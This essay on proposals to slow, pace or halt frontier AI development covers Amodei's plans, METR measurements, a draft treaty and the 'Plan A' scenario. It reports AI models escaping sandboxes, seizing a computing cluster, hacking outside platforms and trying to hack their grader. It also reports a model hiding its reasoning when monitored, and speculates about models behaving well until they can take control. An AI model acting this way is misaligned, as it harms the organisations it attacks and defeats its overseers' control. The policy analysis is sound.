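# Slowing or halting AI development: how much each would achieve, and what counts as a meaningful pause

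## What slowing, pausing and halting AI development mean

Frontier AI development is research and training aimed at building general AI systems more capable than any that exist. A general system can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing code, summarizing a contract and working on a mathematical proof, unlike single-purpose software such as a chess program. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this work. Researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of these companies have proposed restraining it, mostly because they fear that capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control the systems. Some want to slow development and others want to stop it. Opponents think either would do more harm than good.

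To build a new model, a developer trains a very large neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, first on text and other data and then on tasks with feedback. Training requires compute (computing power, which comes from specialized chips in data centers), data, researchers to design the training, and methods (the algorithms and techniques that turn the rest into a capable model). Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Better methods reach the same capability with fewer operations, an improvement called algorithmic progress. Effective compute combines training compute with the efficiency of the methods, so a company that doubles both has four times as much effective compute as before.

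The boundary between these inputs became less clear during 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists coding agents, AI programs that write and run code with little supervision, as an input alongside data, human labor and compute. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. AI models now do part of the work of building better AI models, which is called recursive self-improvement and can speed up progress.

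### A capability line over time

A graph of the best existing model's capability over time shows how the proposals differ. The default pace is how fast the line would rise if nobody did anything to restrain it. Under a slowdown, the line still rises, but less steeply than the default. A halt stops capability gains entirely, whether or not anyone plans to end it, so the line is flat. A pause is a halt that its backers intend to end, on a set date or when a condition is met, so the line is flat for a while and then rises again.

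Delay is the horizontal gap between two such lines at a given level of capability, such as the ability to do everything a human AI researcher does. If the default line reaches that level at date *T*₀ and the restrained line reaches it at *T*₁, the delay is *T*₁ − *T*₀. For example, if a restraint moves the date from January 2029 to July 2030, the delay is eighteen months, whether the line stayed flat for a year and a half or rose more slowly for several years.

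Once a restraint is in force, nobody can observe how capabilities would have advanced without it, so every figure for delay rests on an estimate. Laws and agreements also act on the inputs to AI development rather than on capabilities themselves. A ban on very large training runs, for example, leaves researchers free to improve their methods, so capabilities may keep rising even if the measure is called a pause.

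### From slowing down to pacing

Until late 2022, people who worried about extinction from AI mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. That, at least, was the impression of the researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, who wanted the idea to get a proper hearing and defined it broadly. For Grace, slowing down dangerous AI includes any of the following:

- reducing the speed of AI progress in general, as would happen if funding declined;
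- shifting effort away from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes, for example if people and money moved from very large models to other projects;
- halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which might mean forever for some systems.

Only the first of these is a slowdown in the narrow sense, and the last is a halt of limited scope. Grace also listed other practical measures, most of them undramatic. People can decline to work on AI progress or fund it, and can press researchers, investors and chipmakers to do the same. They can publicize the dangers, organize worried researchers, or write precautions in advance for well-defined situations. Governments can restrict the production and sale of chips. Laboratories can publish less, as Leo Szilárd and other physicists did in the 1940s to avoid helping German nuclear research. Grace also complained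 that people tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, when its length is worth estimating.

The best-known request for a pause came three months later, on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which now has 31,810 signatories, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that it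 was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

Later in 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant. The blogger Scott Alexander sorted their positions into five groups in the Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought*.

A *simple pause* means stopping for six months or somewhat longer, starting immediately, as the letter requested. The organizers could find nobody to defend it. Most participants expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case the pause would cause almost no delay. They also feared that careful developers would lose ground to careless ones, and that unused computing capacity would allow a sudden jump afterwards. Supporters of a *surgical pause*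 would wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have advanced models to experiment on, and then stop for slightly less time than the nearest rival needs to catch up. The leading company could in principle do this alone. Alexander conceded that nobody may know when the moment has come or how large the lead is.

A *regulatory pause* lasts until a competent regulator exists. David Manheim, a participant in the debate, proposed an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small systems without close review and test new frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or spreading copies of themselves. Alexander expected such an agency to be so overcautious that progress would slow by orders of magnitude or stop. A *total stop* appeals to people who think that an advanced AI could deceive the regulator or do catastrophic harm during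 the tests. Alexander thought it might delay advanced AI by a few decades, until better methods and cheaper chips let almost anyone train a powerful model. Those who favored *no pause* thought that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, was going well and that an interruption would damage it.

On the graph, the simple and surgical pauses are flat stretches that differ in length and start date, and the total stop is a flat line that lasts as long as anyone can maintain it. The regulatory pause is a flat stretch followed by a much shallower climb. The classification leaves out a plain slowdown, in which developers keep training better models throughout but take longer over each step.

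The heads of the leading companies asked for that three years later. In the meantime, some campaigners had moved toward a stricter demand. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement, with about 134,000 signatures to date, in favor of prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. He said this did not mean halting model training, The Indian Express reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its direction. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, but Amodei and Altman had not. Amodei explained that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about the risks. By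 the summer of 2026, AI systems were showing early signs of improving their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked outside platforms.

### The default pace in late 2026

How much a slowdown would change depends on how fast AI capabilities would grow without one. The most widely cited measure of that growth is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. On November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are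 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when it doubles every seven months.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, and the model usually finishes them far sooner. The level of the line is much less certain than such figures suggest. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated one model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. The slope is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human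 times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons there are far shorter than METR's trend would predict and, at OpenAI, are growing far more slowly. OpenAI's data support at least the first claim. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is near three hours, far below 27. But their success rate on such tasks was 23% in March. Doubling it in seven months is a fast default pace by ordinary standards, even if it falls well short of the benchmark trend.

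There is also evidence that progress is speeding up. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that, on tasks that are easy to measure, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but thought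 the size of the effect was hard to state exactly.

Heavy spending supports this pace. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in the whole of 2026, or about $2 billion a day. Amazon plans to spend the most, at $220 billion, and Meta the least, at $135 billion to $145 billion. These totals cover far more than frontier development, because the same data centers run AI products for customers and ordinary cloud services, and Amazon's figure includes its other businesses. But most of the quarter's money went into chips and server sites, according to Financial Times reporting in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. After paying for their investments,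 Google, Meta and Amazon were a combined $45.2 billion short in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier.

Investment on this scale pays for chips, salaries, experiments and the computing power that runs the coding agents. Yet METR did not find that extra computing power explained the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so the pace of progress depends less on money than the totals suggest. If the link is nonetheless strong, limiting spending without forbidding anything might remove most of the progress that a ban would remove, and slowing AI development could then amount to nearly the same thing as stopping it.

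## The case for slowing without stopping

People who want to slow AI development without stopping it think that safety research needs both time and capable models to study. A halt would give researchers time but no better models to study. At the default pace, better models arrive before anyone has understood the previous ones. The most detailed argument for slowing without stopping comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down.

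### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names two developments that persuaded him. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models do a growing share of the work to build their successors. He fears this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and thinks developers should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". METR later found a speed-up at Anthropic, which supports his claim, although the finding covers only one company.

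The second is the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running unreleased models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from other computers. Fist and Khan describe what happened next in *Should we pace AI self improvement*. Separate copies of the models found ways to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They found flaws in software they could reach, shared them with each other, broke out of the sandboxes and took control of an OpenAI computing cluster. From there they launched a swarm of agents with internet access, which hacked several organizations, including Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the targets had nothing to do with the task OpenAI had set. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

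The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also does not treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

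Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was less alarmed. In a September discussion on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, he said it was unsurprising that a thousand copies of a very persistent model did strange things when given a hard task and few safeguards, or that a model hacked when told to. This is a reason to doubt the more dramatic interpretations of the incident, but it is a weaker response to Amodei, because companies will keep giving hard tasks to many copies of persistent models, and the models will get better at hacking.

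Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models now can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities and they used it for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his uses for the time: "operational excellence" within the companies, alignment, longer testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

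On this view, the value of a delay is its length multiplied by how much researchers can learn per month. Amodei thinks they could learn almost nothing in 2023 but can learn a lot now.

### From three steps to five principles

The September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, from METR for example, the same kind of access as employees, including desks, badges and company laptops. The evaluators check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei points to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. This step would let outsiders verify a promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it immediately.

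Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid some of these agreements, so governments would have to help. Third, the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and might later seek a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

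On November 30, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. It has five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out as follows:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before release, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators may block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
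3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to build later frontier models, although safety work can start at once. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power, and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

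The fourth principle targets full self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. Amodei does not object to AI assisting human developers. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law would remain liable for harm it caused.

A law like this would slow development partly by stopping it. Under the second and fifth principles, a regulator could hold up a training run for as long as safety lagged behind. Capability would then rise in steps, with a pause at each threshold where safety was not ready. The length of each pause would depend on where the thresholds were set, and Amodei does not propose any values. Lax thresholds would barely change the default pace, while very strict ones could stop frontier development for years. The waiting period does have a specified length, but Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting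 period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that it would add about four months, far less than the year or two Amodei wants.

### What the other companies endorsed

Several of Amodei's competitors supported the September essay within days, but not all endorsed the same thing. Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Altman also ruled out stopping. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he expects progress to remain rapid but thinks it should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) are costly. Altman thus treats the slowdown as a by-product of safety work, whereas Amodei also wants companies to agree to limit the speed itself.

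Others at OpenAI have gone further. Days before Amodei's essay appeared, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, promised to advocate international approaches to determining "when and how development should slow or stop" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. By then, OpenAI had interrupted the training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold while it built new safeguards.

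Elon Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right." In an interview that summer, Musk suggested that competitors should get a week or two to review each new model. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. He has proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, that would design tests in areas relevant to national security. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of embedded evaluators. But he insisted that a handful of companies must not control the process, and Huamani quotes him asking for broad representation across countries and fields, including academia.

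Nearly all these statements include some kind of outside testing. None gives a target speed, so the executives could all keep their word and still disagree about whether frontier development should take 10% longer or three times as long.

### Preparing to slow down later

The word "pacing" came from an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. Its 1,224 initial signatories wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.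 Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist signed. Signatories made up an estimated 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn headcounts. Altman said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI helped with the wording. The modest request attracted people who disagree about what should follow. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban.

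The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the letter's reasoning in August 2026 and found some empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of AI research. In one open-ended AI safety project, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. METR projects in a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

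What would follow is less clear. Automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, if data run short or if skill at problems with checkable answers does not carry over to messier work. If it speeds progress up, the institute sees three main dangers. New capabilities could help attackers, for instance in designing viruses, before defenders have time to respond. Companies could lose control of their models. One company could gain an enormous advantage by using models internally that nobody else has.

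The institute therefore proposes a conditional form of pacing. The government first specifies which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and sets thresholds. Nothing slows down unless a company passes a threshold, in which case the government encourages it to move researchers and computing power to other work. They could help bring existing AI into wider use, or make further automation safer through research on the models or better defenses against cyberattacks and disease. Even then, capabilities might improve much faster than they do today, so pacing would be a slowdown only compared with a default pace that nobody has yet seen. The institute gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was a large jump in hacking ability. Pacing might prevent a jump of that size from happening every day and still allow very rapid progress.

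For now, the institute recommends 23 preparatory measures, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and technology for verifying how other parties use their AI chips. The measures are meant to target only serious and irreversible harms, interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if the risks prove small. They are also meant to avoid penalizing more cautious companies and countries or creating a regulator that others could misuse. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit they are not certain pacing would do more good than harm. They want preparation anyway, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers.

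This version of the case for slowing requires the least sacrifice, since little is lost if the danger never appears. Its weakness is that a government could have very little time to respond effectively after the first clear sign of danger if automated research accelerates as suddenly as the letter's signatories fear. Some of the 23 measures, such as securing more electricity for AI and making data centers easier to build, would also raise the default pace of development.

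### Why not pause?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason counts against a pause that China ignores. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei's September essay treats a full global pause as unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify. But the global speed limit he hopes for would also need verification, and probably more of it, since inspectors would have to judge how fast a permitted activity was going. A slowdown would postpone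 cures too, so the benefits of AI are a better reason to keep any delay short than to prefer a slowdown to a pause. The case therefore depends mostly on the belief that people can build AI safely with a modest amount of extra time. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how Anthropic would discover that the belief was wrong.

Some practical arguments for a slowdown do not depend on China. Under one possible rule, AI would take five to ten years to make as much progress as it made in 2025. The rule could begin as soon as governments were ready and continue until superintelligence arrived, so nobody would have to choose the right moment to start or end it. Researchers would keep getting better models to study, and workers, students and legislators would have years to adapt.

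Most of these advantages also apply to a pause. Choosing the right speed for a slowdown is hard, as is choosing the right date to start a pause. If nobody can tell when it is safe to end a pause, nobody can tell when it is safe to build the next model during a slowdown either. Slow progress does provide some extra evidence. The industry learned a good deal from the July incident, for example, which did not cause a catastrophe. The usefulness of such evidence depends on whether the failures of weaker models resemble those of stronger ones. A pause would also give society time to adapt, although a slowdown lets people see more clearly what they are adapting to.

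The argument that safety research needs new models is weaker than it first appears. Alignment may eventually need more advanced models than today's, but researchers do not yet fully understand the models they have, and they have put little effort into the theory, which does not require more advanced ones. Amodei himself describes current models as an almost endless source of insight, which suggests that safety researchers could keep working for a long time without new ones. If the work stalled, governments could end the pause and let capabilities rise slowly.

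A better argument for slowing is that pauses do not maximize the time spent at the capability levels that matter most, as felipecalerof writes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* Suppose the most important models to study are those that would appear over the next twelve months at the default pace, and the world can manage a total delay of two years. Slowing progress to a third of the default pace would stretch those twelve months to thirty-six, spreading the extra time evenly over the whole range of capabilities. A two-year pause would spend all the extra time at one level, and progress through the rest of the range would then continue at full speed. The pause is at least as good if that level is the right one to study, but if the worst problems appear only in slightly more capable models, researchers will have spent two years studying the wrong ones.

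This advantage remains despite the reply, but any measure that spreads out the delay would share it. A series of short pauses, each lasting until scientists broadly agree that they understand the best existing models, would have the same effect. Amodei's fifth principle could work similarly, though he rejects the word "pause".

### Measuring the pace

A slowdown requires someone to judge how capable the best models are and how fast they are improving. Lambert argues on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, but he still prefers pacing to a pause.

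The evidence from 2026 largely supports his view. In August, according to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a new, steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. A regulator deciding that month whether AI was speeding up would have had conflicting results. METR's range for a single model in January ran from under two hours to more than twenty, which would not show whether the model exceeded a legal threshold of eight hours. The models in the July incident were also unreleased, so outsiders could not have tested them beforehand without the developer's help.

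Some parts of the pacing plan need much less precision than others. Evaluators inside a company don't need to know exactly how capable its agents are to check whether it monitors them. For a waiting period, a regulator only has to decide whether a new model is much more capable than the last one, and then time the wait. The objection is strongest against capability thresholds, which both Amodei's fifth principle and the Institute for Progress's proposal rely on. An error there could allow a dangerous training run or stop a harmless one. A ban on all frontier training would also need inspectors, but they would not have to measure how capable the models were.

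## The case that only a halt is enough

Advocates of a halt argue that without a reliable way to measure capabilities, nobody can tell how close today's models are to the level at which people would lose control of them. They add that crossing this level may be irreversible, because an AI capable of taking control could probably keep it. A slowdown would delay the crossing, but the result would be the same unless researchers had learned by then how to make such a system safe.

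### Driving in fog

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He first took Amodei's call for pacing as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, when the driver needed to stop. Amodei's second essay convinced him that this reading was too generous, and *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the 50 to 85.

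The reason is a promise in that essay that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, it takes six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach the point where the company can no longer stop its AI from seizing control. He also supposes that each wait stops all progress and leaves no overhang, meaning unused capacity that would allow a jump afterwards. Under those assumptions, the promise would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

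Both assumptions make the 14-day promise look more effective than it would be. Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many, and research with older models would continue during the waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a delay of only about two to four weeks. By the same arithmetic, six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two he hopes for. The calculation therefore counts against the 14-day promise more than against waiting periods in general. The fog comparison applies to both, since delaying the car by a year doesn't stop it from going over the edge.

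Anthropic will not adopt the longer waits unless its competitors have to do the same. Häggström rejects this condition on moral grounds, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He therefore supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", one side of a recent debate about what OpenAI, Anthropic and their employees ought to do.

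### Why there may be no warning

The comparison works only if the fog is that thick. A driver who can see thirty meters ahead can safely creep forward, because the car can stop within that distance. For an AI developer, seeing ahead means having tests that show a model is dangerous before it can do irreversible harm.

Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that such tests exist. He is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and plans for advanced AI. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, the interviewer asked him why companies could not fix problems as they appear, as OpenAI would presumably do after the Hugging Face incident. He answered that some failures stay hidden until it is too late. A very capable model with the wrong aims might understand its situation and behave well until it no longer had to, so developers would get no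 feedback on the one kind of error they had to avoid.

There are early signs of this problem. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in which the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought (its written reasoning), it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Good behavior in a test is now weaker evidence of safety than it was when models could not recognize one, though these results don't show that Astra had bad aims, since a harmless model can also recognize a test.

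Kokotajlo also expects the necessary delays to add up. Developers may change methods several times on the way to superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task), with many training runs for each method, and may have to stop and restart more than once. He thinks that a few months will not be enough, that the work will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research.

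### A draft treaty to stop

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think present methods are likely to produce AI that nobody can control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the full text of a possible treaty. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, and as many other countries as possible would join. It would limit new training runs by the amount of compute they use:

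- above 10²⁴ FLOP, countries would prohibit training;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run and check that it used only approved methods;
- below 10²² FLOP, developers could train without approval or monitoring.

The upper limit is lower than the compute used to train many models already in use in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model with that much compute. The limit is low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because algorithmic progress lets developers train more capable models within any fixed limit over time.

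To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, 16 would take about four years to reach the upper limit and two weeks to reach the lower one. A small group could therefore break the approval rule in secret, but could hardly train anything close to the frontier.

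The treaty would also ban research toward superintelligence and research that would make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable, because better methods would otherwise raise capabilities without any large training run. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue. Countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, efforts to disrupt their projects.

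Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for all this did not exist in 2025. They therefore suggest reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust between governments, and adding more demanding commitments as concern grows. They want governments to act before there are clear signs of danger, because no method can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once developers have trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments must also control how people use the model.

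That warning matters more now than when they wrote it. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for most of the company's recent speed-up. If so, permitted models running on permitted chips could do much of the forbidden research, and interviewing a few thousand scientists would not reveal it. Scher and colleagues thought their terms would be enough if governments adopted them immediately. A government adopting them at the end of 2026 would probably also need stricter control over the use of existing models.

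### Why the halt would last so long

The treaty has no end date. Its restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project would have to be ready to continue development cautiously. World leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power before letting development resume.

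A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but Scher and colleagues see no way to know in advance whether it would be long enough. They therefore think governments should prepare for a long halt, which they can end early if the work goes well. The case for caution doesn't require certainty that AI will kill everyone. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and in fields such as nuclear power, governments demand strict precautions against much smaller risks.

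In February 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former British minister, called on Britain to lead efforts toward the prohibition of superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute's statement had sought in 2025 (Hunt 2026, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). He argued that the leading military powers also have a reason to join, since a country that puts AI into its weapons could lose control of them.

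### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants to stop too, but not permanently at today's level. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, published in July 2026, in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries behave as the authors expect them to. The recommended course is called Plan A. Without it, the authors' timeline has superintelligence arriving in 2030. With it, superintelligence arrives in 2040, a delay of ten years. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives these dates for the plan:

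- **2029:** The United States and China reach an agreement and stop training new models. People continue to use existing ones.
- **2030:** Most of the world's countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development.
- **2030 to 2035:** Capabilities rise step by step, up to the level of the best human experts.
- **2035 to 2039:** Capabilities stay at that level while researchers work on alignment.
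- **From 2040:** Governments relax the limits, on condition that the systems are demonstrably safe, and allow progress to superintelligence.

Under Plan A, AI capabilities therefore stay level briefly, rise, stay level for longer, and then rise again. Semafor describes the plan as a pause of a couple of years, which leaves out most of the restraint. If researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, the world can also extend the second pause indefinitely, keeping AI at expert level.

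While AI capabilities are rising, the United States and China would raise a shared limit on them at the same rate. Companies would have to publish their research methods so that rivals could catch up and everyone could see unsafe work. Before development resumed, the two countries would locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centers that each side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that they would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

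The expert-level models are the most dangerous part of the plan. Developers would not assume that these models shared human aims, so they would keep the models in guarded data centers with connections too slow for a model to copy itself out, have AIs from other companies monitor them, and pass anything suspicious to people. Kokotajlo thinks a billion such models, working a hundred times as fast as humans, could plausibly solve alignment within a few years, provided they were honestly trying to help.

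The plan also includes a safeguard in case the agreement collapses. After a decade of construction, a renewed race would use much more compute than the old one. In the scenario, China therefore builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, each close to the other side's forces. If the agreement failed, each country would destroy its new chips before the other could seize them, and the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped.

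Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 15% chance that it ends in total catastrophe. He still supports the plan because he considers every alternative worse.

### Pausing before the talks

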